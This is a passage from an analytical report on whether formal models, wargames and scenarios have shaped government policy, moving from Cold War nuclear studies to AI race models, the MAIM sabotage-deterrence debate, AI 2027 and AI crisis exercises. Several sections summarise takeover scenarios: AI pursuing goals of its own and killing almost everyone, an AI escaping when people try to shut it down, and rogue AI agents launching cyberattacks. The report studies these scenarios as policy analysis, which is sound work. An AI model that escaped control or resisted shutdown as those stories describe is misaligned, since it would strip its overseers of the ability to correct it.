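The Federal Air Marshal Service and the Coast Guard later adopted related programs. The developers report that a Coast Guard team in Boston studied the patrols from an attacker's point of view and thought they deterred attacks better after the change than before. This is useful evidence, but attacks on ports and airports are so rare that nobody can say how many the schedules prevented.

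### Repetition and feedback

Officers at the airport saw a new schedule every day and quickly learned whether they could work with it. The CIA's analysts had more valuable evidence, a long run of forecasts to compare with events, but made little use of the model. In these two cases, officials' use of a model depended more on its convenience than on its accuracy.

The difference may come from what each model replaced. ARMOR took over a chore, whereas Bueno de Mesquita's program did part of what country experts considered their own job. Using it also meant trusting a calculation over their own judgement, and they may not have known how good that judgement was. Friedman writes that the idea that anyone could measure the accuracy of such judgements was new to every group of officers and officials he worked with.

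Repeating a wargame doesn't provide this kind of feedback. CSIS's 24 games about Taiwan show how much the result varies between players who follow the same rules, but not whether the rules are right. An official who hears the same finding from several games may think it better tested than it is.

### Comparing the explanations

The historical cases allow a rough test of six explanations for a model's success. A model may have succeeded because the decision-maker or close advisers heard the result, because it came with a remedy they could adopt, or because its main finding fitted on one chart. It may also have succeeded because officials took part in person, because a shock had just made the subject urgent, or because the result suited interests they already had.

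| Case | Access | Usable remedy | One chart | Took part | Recent shock | Suited interests | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paxson's bomber study, 1950 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | The Air Force rejected it |
| RAND's bomber-base study, 1951–54 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Headquarters changed its plan |
| War plan, Eisenhower, 1960 | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No | He was frightened but approved it |
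| War plan, McNamara, 1961 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | He had it revised |
| Kent's missile-defence study, 1964 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | McNamara gained a better argument for his view |
| Sigma games, 1964 | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Johnson escalated |
| Silo calculations, 1974–83 | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Partly | Both camps used them |
| Proud Prophet, 1983 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Weinberger may have changed his mind, but doctrine stayed |
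| Dark Winter, 2001 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | It probably added urgency to vaccination |
| RAND's Baltic games, 2014–16 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | NATO sent a smaller force than RAND wanted |
| Crimson Contagion, 2019 | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Most of the problems remained when COVID-19 arrived |

Whether a model reached officials does little to explain whether it persuaded them, because almost all of them did reach officials. Some, like the Mathematica reports on arms negotiation, may have failed because they didn't. But Eisenhower and Lyndon Johnson's advisers heard unwelcome findings and carried on as before.

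A simple chart seems to help a finding spread, but it did not help Edwin Paxson, and both sides in the silo dispute had charts.

Jacquelyn Schneider is among the enthusiastic advocates of having officials take part in games, and she cites Schelling's 1961 Berlin game. But she also says in the Hoover Institution's *Wargaming* that both teams thought they had won, so they may have learned different lessons. Senior players in the Sigma games disputed the results, while the officers who changed the bomber plan had only attended briefings.

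A recent shock makes officials readier to listen, and perhaps experts readier to help. Desch (2015), in *Technique Trumps Relevance*, argues that American social scientists feel less tension between rigour and usefulness in wartime, and that the tension returns in peacetime. But a shock can also favour the opposite policy to the one a model supports. In August 1964, a month before one of the Sigma games, the clashes in the Gulf of Tonkin led Congress to authorise force in Vietnam. Paxson's study came out the year after the first Soviet atomic test and still failed. Where a shock did precede a change, as with Crimea and the Baltic games, the shock itself may explain the change.

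The availability of a usable remedy is the explanation that best fits the table. In all six cases with a remedy, officials made some plausible use of the result, while in the other five they mostly rejected it, changed nothing or kept arguing. The war plan is the most informative case because it appalled both Eisenhower and McNamara, but only McNamara had an alternative strategy and the time to change the plan.

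The fit is suspiciously neat, though, because a remedy is easy to call unusable once officials have refused it. RAND's 1956 proposals are a fairer test. The Air Force could afford them, but SAC kept its bombers on alert instead of sheltering them. That choice suited a command that valued flying and expected to strike first. A remedy therefore also has to be acceptable to the people who carry it out.

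This makes the last two explanations hard to separate. Both account for decisions better than for beliefs, because an official may already have believed a result that suits his interests, as McNamara largely did about missile defence.

The clearest changes of belief came when an official was wrong or ignorant about a physical effect and could accept the answer without admitting that his own policy had failed. John Foster Dulles accepted the estimates of Russian deaths, and Fidel Castro reportedly accepted the warning about fallout over Cuba, without needing a chart, an exercise or a new policy to adopt.

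The 1963 finding that led Kennedy to speak of a nuclear stalemate was also more credible because it came from military officers, who have little to gain by reporting that they can no longer win.

### Accuracy

Nobody can check how accurate most of these models were, because the wars they described never happened. A persuasive warning may also prevent the event that would have tested it. In the few cases where models have been partly tested, there is no sign that officials preferred the better ones.

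The Sigma games and Crimson Contagion got a good deal right but changed little. Dark Winter reached the vice-president even though it assumed a much higher infection rate than government modellers did, and RAND's Baltic games became famous even though they assumed a stronger Russian army than the one that invaded Ukraine.

Accuracy does not stop a model from persuading officials. RAND's calculations of what bombs would do to parked aircraft were sound as far as anyone can tell, and they helped to change a plan. Sigma's lack of a usable remedy would have been a problem whether or not the umpires were right about Hanoi.

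But some choices that make a model persuasive can also make it less accurate. An organiser who wants an urgent result can choose a high infection rate or a short warning time, and one who wants a clear result can leave out the range of possible results. Officials who pay little attention to error margins and seldom learn how past forecasts turned out are unlikely to notice. This did little harm at the airport, because a bad schedule lasted only a day and an officer could change it. The Air Force had only one chance to decide where to build its bases in the 1950s, and it would have taken a war to show whether RAND was right.

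## Have formal models of an AI race influenced governments?

Governments often describe the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as a race. In 2025 the White House called its AI plan "Winning the Race", but a government can use that phrase without drawing on game theory. In most of the formal models, racing could end in disaster for everyone. Officials seem to have become more worried about advanced AI, but this is weak evidence that a model persuaded them. In September 2025, supporters of the best-known deterrence argument conceded that few people yet held the beliefs that the argument depends on.

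### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a simple model of an AI race that many later modellers have built on. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, regardless of the safety levels the other teams chose.

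A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose *µ* is 2, *e* is 1, and two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2. If each team knows both capabilities, the leader cannot take many precautions without risking defeat. At a safety level of 0.5 it would score 1.0, and the weaker team could beat it by choosing a safety level of 0.19 and scoring 1.01. The weaker team would then have only a 19 per cent chance of success, but it prefers that to losing. The leader can be sure of winning only if it cuts its safety level to 0.3, which leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

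If each team knows only its own capability, its best safety level in this example is half that capability. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.75 and still wins, with a 25 per cent risk of disaster. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, both take full precautions. Cutting safety by 0.1 would raise a team's chance of winning by 5 percentage points, but it would add a 10 per cent risk of disaster in the half of cases the team would have won anyway, so the team would gain nothing.

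The formulas also give the average risk of disaster over all the capabilities two teams might have. A lower *µ* means cutting corners matters more and capability matters less.

| *µ* | *e* | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Less enmity never increases the risk. More competitors usually do. With five teams, the risks in the first row rise to 60, 67 and 67 per cent. Surprisingly, knowledge also increases the risk, though the last row shows that sharing it can be safer than each team knowing only about itself. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 were close to knowing nothing, because nobody could say how hard the problem was. Companies that constantly test their models against their rivals' know more.

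### What later models changed

The policies a model supports depend heavily on who suffers from a disaster. *To regulate or not* (2019) assumes that a disaster hurts only the careless developer, which gives each developer a selfish reason to be careful. More recent modellers usually assume that a disaster hurts everyone, so a careless developer can still ruin a careful one.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that choose between pausing and racing to superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds people at almost all economically important work. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and the model varies how bad the catastrophe would be.

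A simplified version with two equal states shows how the harm from a catastrophe matters. In this version, a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 0 and a catastrophe −*C*, and a state that races has a 70 per cent chance of beating one that pauses.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0.5 | 0.3 − 0.105*C* |
| **Race** | 0.595 − 0.105*C* | 0.425 − 0.15*C* |

If *C* is below about 0.9, both states race. If it is above about 2.8, both pause, whatever they expect the other to do. In between, each does best by copying the other, so the outcome depends on trust. Roussel and colleagues also consider a race in which one state is ahead. The leader may then pause while the weaker state races to catch up. They find that a smaller prize for winning and moderate uncertainty about the technology both make a mutual pause easier.

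They argue that states increasingly have reason to pause because people see the cost of losing control as rising. Their evidence includes open letters and opinion polls, which show what researchers and voters think. But *C* is a judgement, like the value of a surprise attack in the nuclear games, and the judgement that matters is that of national leaders. Two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

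In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, asked when two profit-seeking companies would do this without being forced. Suppose both companies' profits would grow by 10 per cent a year if they raced, and by 5 per cent if they slowed to the pace of safety research, which is half as fast. Both would be better off slowing down if racing carried a constant risk of disaster above 5 per cent a year, though each might still want to race ahead alone. In the full model, companies always race if the risk is low and may race or slow down if it is moderate. If it is high, racing at full speed is no longer stable.

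Fudenberg and Koh also found that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their latest models, because a company that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. This seems to contradict the 2013 result that knowledge is dangerous, but teams in the 2013 model choose their precautions only once, while these companies keep watching and responding to each other. The newer model is closer to how AI companies behave, so it is a better guide to whether governments should require companies to disclose what they have built.

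*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race among three AI companies. In the model, competing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates AI engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If a common rule limited how much computing power each company could use to make AI more capable, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 per cent to about 4 per cent. Requiring every company to use a quarter of its computing power for safety, without limiting speed, would lower the chance only to about 54 per cent.

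Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, then set the strength of competition so that the companies would choose that speed. Only the 69 months is a result, and it depends on assumptions about how quickly safety research makes AI less dangerous. If safety research taught the companies nothing, slowing down could increase the risk, because they would spend longer running dangerous systems. Gan calls the numbers illustrative and also reports results for a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, but an official who hears only "18 months against 69" will not know about these caveats.

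### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that a state that built superintelligence first might dominate all its rivals or lose control of it, and that its rivals would sabotage the project rather than accept either risk. The rivals could start with covert interference, then escalate to cyberattacks and eventually missile strikes on data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that if every state expects this, none will make an all-out attempt, and calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction.

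The argument depends on how states rank the outcomes. Invented numbers make the ranking clearer:

| Outcome | State that might race | Its rival |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 |
| The state races and dominates | 100 | 0 |
| The state races, and sabotage stops it | 20 | 20 |

The threat is believable because the rival prefers 20 to 0. If sabotage works with probability *p*, and the state dominates when sabotage fails, racing is worth 100 − 80*p* to the state. Holding back is better only if sabotage is more likely to work than to fail.

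For sabotage to be worthwhile, the rival must also believe that the project would bring dominance. If it thinks the chance is only a half, waiting is worth 30, while sabotage that is certain to succeed is worth only 20. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney gave several reasons to doubt that the project would bring dominance: AI might improve gradually, a rival might steal the leading model, and nuclear weapons might still deter a state that had superintelligence. They also pointed out that an attack on American data centres could lead to nuclear war, which would make sabotage worth much less than 20.

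Hendrycks and Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that a lead of a few months could become overwhelming once AI systems did all the research needed to build their successors. They called this automated research an "intelligence recursion" and proposed it as the trigger for sabotage.

In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) questioned whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone, since a state loses its project whether it gives it up or a rival sabotages it. In the table, this would bring the racing state's 60 down towards 20. If giving up and being sabotaged were both worth 20, any chance of success would make racing worthwhile. Karl Mueller had also worked on RAND's Baltic wargames.

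Hendrycks and Khoja answered that threatening sabotage would help even if a state kept racing. The state would have to spend money on protecting its data centres, it might choose less dangerous methods, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They also doubted that any state would race regardless of such threats. This is a reasonable case for threatening sabotage, but it is a more modest claim than saying the threat would stop states from racing.

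Another objection is that sabotage may only delay a project. MIRI, a research institute that favours stopping advanced AI development much earlier, points out in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that developers can restore a damaged model from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached.

MIRI also thinks states would struggle to see when a rival had crossed the line that would justify sabotage. AI takes over research gradually, and the last steps might happen too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Jason Ross Arnold raised similar doubts in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*.

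Hendrycks and Khoja said that most projections allow months or years between fully automated research and superintelligence. They added that a threat does not need a precise trigger. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. But everyone would notice such an attack, whereas a secret research project might look like ordinary business until it was nearly finished.

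Wildeford and Delaney listed seven features that made nuclear deterrence work, including visible attacks, a known attacker and weapons that could survive an attack and be used to hit back. They found that AI did not clearly have any of them. The reply was that MAIM relies on attacking first, so a state does not need to survive an attack or even know who carried it out.

This answers much of the list, but it gives up crisis stability, in which neither side gains by striking first. MAIM works only if a first strike would succeed, and a strike becomes less likely to succeed as the rival's project advances. A government unsure how far the project has advanced therefore has a reason to attack early. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information could cause early attacks, but they blame the race itself and think agreed rules would make such attacks less likely.

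Some RAND analysts have returned to the older idea. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the United States resilient enough that a rival's breakthrough would not be decisive, and draws on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. In the payoff table, resilience would raise the rival's payoff of 0, giving the rival less reason to attack.

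### Signs of influence

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) correctly argues that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it. In a nuclear exchange model, by contrast, officials' beliefs had no effect on how many missiles would survive. A government could plan sabotage in secret, but the plan would not deter rivals who didn't know about it, so a state that adopted MAIM would have to tell them what it would attack and why.

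The best evidence on whether governments had accepted this by September 2025 comes from Hendrycks and Khoja, who had every reason to report more progress. They nevertheless agreed with their critics that building superintelligence was not yet widely seen as a grave escalation, and predicted that this would change as national security experts understood the danger. They also wrote that many American security analysts knew of the considerations behind MAIM, but they named nobody, and those analysts may not have accepted the argument.

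The argument's supporters have good access to officials. Schmidt chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which reported to Congress and the president in 2021. The Center for AI Safety has urged policymakers to "put this strategy into action". This shows that supporters have tried to influence policy, but not that they have succeeded. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a set of papers that Perry World House and RAND commissioned from outside experts, shows that people who advise governments are paying attention to the race.

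Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had warned that rivals would sabotage an attempt at dominance, but the White House's July 2025 plan made "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. The plan is hard to read as evidence that the warning persuaded officials, though they could have accepted it and judged the threat too weak to matter.

On 29 September 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI companies, including OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and President Trump issued an executive order to rename AI "super intelligence" across federal agencies (The News International, *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'*, 2026). The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety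 Accord*, 2026). In Axios, Basu summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

Gan notes that the accord has no penalties and leaves each company free to go as fast as it likes, so in his model it would not slow the race. A supporter of the 2013 model could be more hopeful, since audits might raise the winner's safety level. But the accord is poor evidence that officials had used either model. Fudenberg and Koh's paper is dated five days before the signing, and Gan published his afterwards. By then, more than 1,300 computer scientists had called for work on ways to slow AI, and the heads of several leading companies had backed Amodei's proposal. Their public warnings explain the attention to safety at least as well as the models do.

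China's state security minister wrote in September 2026 that American AI posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure (Gunitsky, 2026, *We're all going to die?*). This is consistent with MAIM, which requires states to see a rival's AI as a threat, but a minister worried about hacking could have written the same thing without having thought about superintelligence.

Race models could also have the opposite of their intended effect. An official who remembers only that the fastest team wins may conclude that his country should go faster. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed worse.

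### How far the nuclear comparison holds

The comparison works best for the structure of the problem. In both cases, two sides with a shared interest in avoiding a catastrophe can still cause one because each fears what the other will do. A small change in how bad the catastrophe would be can also reverse the advice in either case.

The comparison with nuclear weapons works less well for the quantities that go into the formal models. Engineers could measure a warhead's yield and fire missiles at a test range to see how far they missed. The estimates were still uncertain and disputed, but they were estimates of physical quantities. AI developers cannot reliably predict how good their next AI model will be at a particular task, such as finding flaws in software. MIRI adds that a finished AI model can improve considerably when people find better ways to use it. A foreign government has to estimate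 both the model's abilities and these later improvements from outside.

The chance that an AI system will escape its developers' control is even harder to estimate. In September 2026, well-known figures in AI mostly put the odds that AI would destroy humanity between 10 and 25 per cent. Gunitsky objects that there are no past cases to calculate such odds from, so the percentages express confidence rather than measured risk. Nuclear analysts had no past war between two nuclear-armed countries to study either, but they did have data on what a nuclear explosion does to a city.

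The size of a lead is also difficult to interpret. In 2025 Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was about six months behind the United States. A six-month lead makes a country 1.4 times as capable if capability doubles every year, but 64 times as capable if AI starts doing its own research and capability doubles every month. Like the "missile gap" that Wohlstetter criticised, a gap measured in months leaves out what matters most, in this case what a country could do with the time.

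Companies are also players in an AI race, because they are building the most advanced AI, whereas the governments in the nuclear models owned the weapons. These companies want profits as well as safety. An American president could promise to slow down and then have to make several competing companies obey. A rival might also threaten the United States over a project that the government had not ordered and did not fully understand.

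Finally, the technology can change before a study is finished. This also happened to nuclear analysts, when Kent's assumption about Soviet missile sites went out of date within a year. But the Air Force's bombers and bases changed slowly enough for RAND to spend 22 months on its first report about them. In Gan's scenario, AI goes from automating AI engineering to surpassing every human scientist in only 18 months.

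## Have scenarios and tabletop exercises changed officials' views of AI risk?

There is good evidence that scenarios and tabletop exercises reached people in government, but very little that they changed officials' beliefs about AI risk. The US vice-president says he has read a story about an AI race, whereas few officials are likely to work through the payoffs in a race model. Since 2018, researchers have also put officials, company staff and students through simulated AI crises. American policy shifted most sharply in 2026, after an AI company announced that its newest model was too good at hacking to release widely.

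### How *AI 2027* was made

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In a 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, co-author Eli Lifland says that people often warned of an AI takeover without working out what one would look like. He and his colleagues wanted to describe one in a story detailed enough for others to dispute.

In the story, AI is speeding up AI research by early 2026. A year later China steals the leading American company's model, which leaves China only a few months behind. By the end of 2027 AI has gone from automating programming to far surpassing people at every mental task. The company finds signs that its AI has goals of its own, and a committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to slow down. In one ending they don't slow down, and in 2030 AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other they slow down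 for a few months and switch to a safer design, and with luck they avoid that outcome.

The authors wrote two endings partly to avoid seeming certain of disaster. They also tried to write a third, in which a much longer pause gave people time to make AI safe, but they could not make the international politics believable.

Only part of the story came from calculation. Its figures for the growth of computing power came directly from an early forecast. The forecasts of when AI would automate programming, and how fast it would improve afterwards, were finished much later, when changing a date would have meant rewriting much of the story. They affected the spacing of some milestones, but mainly served to explain the authors' reasoning.

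The year in the title was the median forecast of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when the writing began. His median had moved to 2028 by publication. The group's timelines model forecast AI that could outdo the best human programmers for December 2028, and Lifland expected it in 2030, according to a 2026 update from the AI Futures Project. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that helped write the timelines forecast, had expected this step to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did.

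A later scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), describes 2027 as the team's most likely year at publication, which is different from a median. Suppose a forecaster gives superhuman AI a 20 per cent chance of arriving in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028 and 10 per cent in 2029, and spreads the other 55 per cent thinly over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the forecaster thinks superhuman AI will probably arrive after 2029.

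Each added detail makes a story less likely to come true as a whole. If five steps each have a 70 per cent chance of following from the one before, the chance of all five happening is only 17 per cent. Lifland gave the particular goals that AI develops in the story a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent. He also thinks that AI with the wrong goals would probably not kill everyone even if it took over, so he considers the story's most frightening event less likely than not.

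But a writer who always picks the most likely next step will also mislead readers, because the story will leave out unlikely events. If something extraordinary has a 3 per cent chance of happening each month, the most likely outcome in any month is that nothing extraordinary happens, yet the chance of at least one such event over three years is about two in three. Lifland thinks the group probably included too few surprises.

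### What Vance said

The best-documented reader in government is Vice-President JD Vance. In February 2025 he warned a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill AI (Adamson and Madhani 2025, *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'*). That May he gave an interview to Ross Douthat of the *New York Times*, who had just interviewed Kokotajlo about his forecasts (Douthat 2025, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*).

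Vance told Douthat, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." He did not name the paper, but he almost certainly meant *AI 2027*. Douthat then asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, and brought up the arms race himself. Vance replied, "The honest answer to that is that I don't know," and asked whether China would pause too, and whether Americans might otherwise find themselves "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

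Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the exchange in his newsletter *AI #117*, was pleasantly surprised. He took Vance to be open to a pause if one was needed and China joined in, and thought this a reasonable starting position. A less generous reading is that the story failed to do what its authors most needed, because Vance's first thought about a pause was that America might lose to China. An official who sees the choice that way will nearly always reject the pause.

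The generous reading is still plausible. Washington had been treating new technologies as contests with China for a decade, so Vance did not need *AI 2027* to give him that idea, but it might have given him a reason not to dismiss a pause immediately.

The rest of the interview suggests that the story had not persuaded him. Asked about jobs, he expected "a relatively slow pace of change" and thought truck drivers would keep working, with better hours and higher pay. In *AI 2027*, machines can do almost any job within three years. He was more worried about teenagers growing attached to chatbots, and about waking up "very soon in a world where there is no cybersecurity".

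Vance's remark shows that *AI 2027* got a senior official's attention, which few forecasts do. There is no known record of what he thought about losing control of AI before he read it. Two months after the interview, the White House published its plan for unchallenged American dominance in AI.

### How the forecasts have held up

By early 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that matches top experts at practically all mental work had moved from 2028 to about 2030. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that he then moved his median for an earlier milestone, the automated coder, from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has reached this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. The group's next update shortened its forecasts slightly more.

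One of the group's newer methods is simple enough to do by hand. The forecaster estimates how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it, subtracts 1, and assumes that the result doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimates that programmers at AI companies now work twice as fast with AI, that the result doubles every five months, and that the automated coder corresponds to a 20-fold speedup. The result therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

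The starting speed is uncertain. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI sped up their work by a factor of about 4, which would shorten the wait to 13 months. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound is 1.04, from a study by the evaluation group METR, which would make the wait 44 months. METR thought its figure was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff may well have overestimated how much their own product helped.

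The AI Futures Project also graded the original story in 2026 and found that events were moving at 70 to 90 per cent of its pace. The story was about right in predicting that automated programming would be the main development of early 2026. It put the best Chinese models six months behind the American leader, and the measured gap was about seven months. But China had not merged its AI companies' work into one national effort, which the story predicted for mid-2026. A survey of how much the public thought about AI also showed no progress towards the predicted level, which the group called its biggest miss.

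The forecasters graded their own work. The grades also depend on the choice of measures, since the group dropped some older predictions from the latest comparison and has lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping researchers when the scenario began. Still, the April 2025 forecast has done better than most people expected when it was made, with events running somewhat behind it 15 months later.

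The revisions probably hurt the story's reputation more than they should have, given its accuracy. Lifland says the title led many people to focus on the exact year. Journalists also reported his later dates as Kokotajlo's. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead tried to correct these misunderstandings in January 2026 in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. An official who remembered only the title would see any later date as a retreat. But a delay of a year or two matters much less when deciding whether the government should prepare at all, because passing laws and setting up inspection agencies can take that long.

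The blogger titotal criticized the timelines model behind the dates. Lifland says that he and his colleagues changed the model in response to some of the points, but he rejected titotal's broader view that this kind of forecasting has little value.

### Forecasting and advocacy

David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused a "doomer industrial complex" of using "fearmongering" about AI to win regulation in its own interest, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. He was attacking a whole movement, but the charge is easy to make against *AI 2027*. The scenario was meant to make the danger feel more real than it does in an abstract argument, and the writer Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. The same team has since published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which sets out what it thinks governments should do.

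AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes *AI 2027* as a forecast and its successor as a recommendation, and argues that people who recommend policies ought to write scenarios too. A general who proposes an invasion has to say which troops will land where and how the enemy might respond. Someone who wants America to win an AI race should similarly have to say what the country would do with its lead in the year before China caught up.

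The group gives an example from its own work. It wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before AI could outdo the best programmers. When it tried to write the scene, it realised that neither country could check the other's compliance, because much of the necessary technology did not exist. It went back and added a crash programme to develop that technology.

The exercise found a real hole in the plan, which is a good reason to write scenarios but a weaker reason to use them to persuade. The authors admit that people tend to think an event more likely once they can picture it, and that a scenario cannot easily show which of its details matter or how confident its writers are. In 1964, Robert Levine made much the same complaint about RAND's crisis games. The authors' remedy is to write several scenarios that start differently, which will not help an official who has time to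 read only one. In their 2026 follow-up, three American companies are nearly level and the dangerous AI escapes when people try to shut it down.

### Intelligence Rising

Participants in an exercise at least have to create some of the story themselves. The longest-running exercise about AI is Intelligence Rising, which began as free-form role-play in 2018 and gained fixed rules in 2019. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, nearly 200 hours in all.

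Two teams play governments, usually those of the United States and China, and two play technology companies. Each turn, a team divides its research effort between different kinds of AI and chooses up to two other actions, such as stealing a rival's model or proposing a treaty, and can keep those actions secret. All the teams commit to their choices before the facilitator announces what happens. The rules track each team's money and its military, diplomatic and cyber power, but the facilitator has to judge the results of most actions, including how safe a team's most advanced AI turns out to be.

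Teams stole each other's models in almost every game. Companies stressed safety when they talked to governments but often neglected it in private. Governments repeatedly reacted late. When one bloc was about to win the race, the other often used military force to stop it from deploying its AI, much as the theory of mutual assured AI malfunction predicts. Games that ended well nearly always involved an agreement between rivals.

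The three facilitators report that running the games made them more worried about a war over AI and more willing to accept a Chinese lead if an agreement protected the independence of Western states. But they had designed the game and decided its outcomes, so they were partly learning from their own judgements. They had written records of only 17 of the 43 games.

The players were also an unusual sample. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where many people already worry about AI. The hosts of the other 38 included universities, think tanks, training courses and four AI companies, but the published breakdown has no category for governments. When such players attack a rival's AI project, they may be repeating an argument they have read. The games are therefore a poor guide to what officials would do, and an even poorer guide to whether playing would change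 an official's mind.

A moderator can steer an exercise with a single ruling. *Beyond human control* (2025), a magazine feature, describes a simulation for 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. That is plausible, but the players had no way to test it.

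### RAND's Day After AGI exercises

RAND has run a series of exercises about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any mental task as well as a person. Participants act as the president's senior security advisers, and someone playing the national security adviser chairs the meeting. The group hears about a crisis, discusses options that their staffs have prepared and recommends a response. Three reports cover 20 sessions: *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) and *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026).

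| Scenario | Crisis | Sessions | What the advice depended on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months; an American company then says it has built AGI and asks for government support | 6 | Whether the first country to build AGI gains a lasting advantage, and whether China or AI itself is the greater danger |
| Robot Insurgency | Rogue AI agents launch a cyberattack around the world | 4 | Whether players blamed China, terrorists or an AI |
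| Viral Uplift | A virus designed by AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to make similar weapons | 10 | Whether AI transforms the biological threat or merely adds to it, and whether to restrict AI models or pursue the people misusing them |

The ten biological sessions involved 119 participants, including senior officials, analysts and technical experts. Their highest priority was better surveillance for new diseases. This is sensible, but a biologist could have recommended it without a scenario about AI, and participants in pandemic exercises had been asking for similar things for 20 years.

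In Two Moonshots, players who mainly feared falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. Those who mainly feared AI itself were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. Players given the same briefing therefore supported opposite policies, depending on what they thought about the danger. Predd and colleagues describe how those judgements shaped the recommendations, but this doesn't show whether the exercise shaped the judgements.

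### The Situation Room and Congress

Officials have also run at least one AI exercise of their own. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, brought several agencies together in the White House Situation Room to work through an AI race with China. They considered trade wars, armed conflict and perhaps AGI. The results are classified. Sullivan conceded in a January 2026 interview with The Verge, *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*, that every scenario had assumed the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China.

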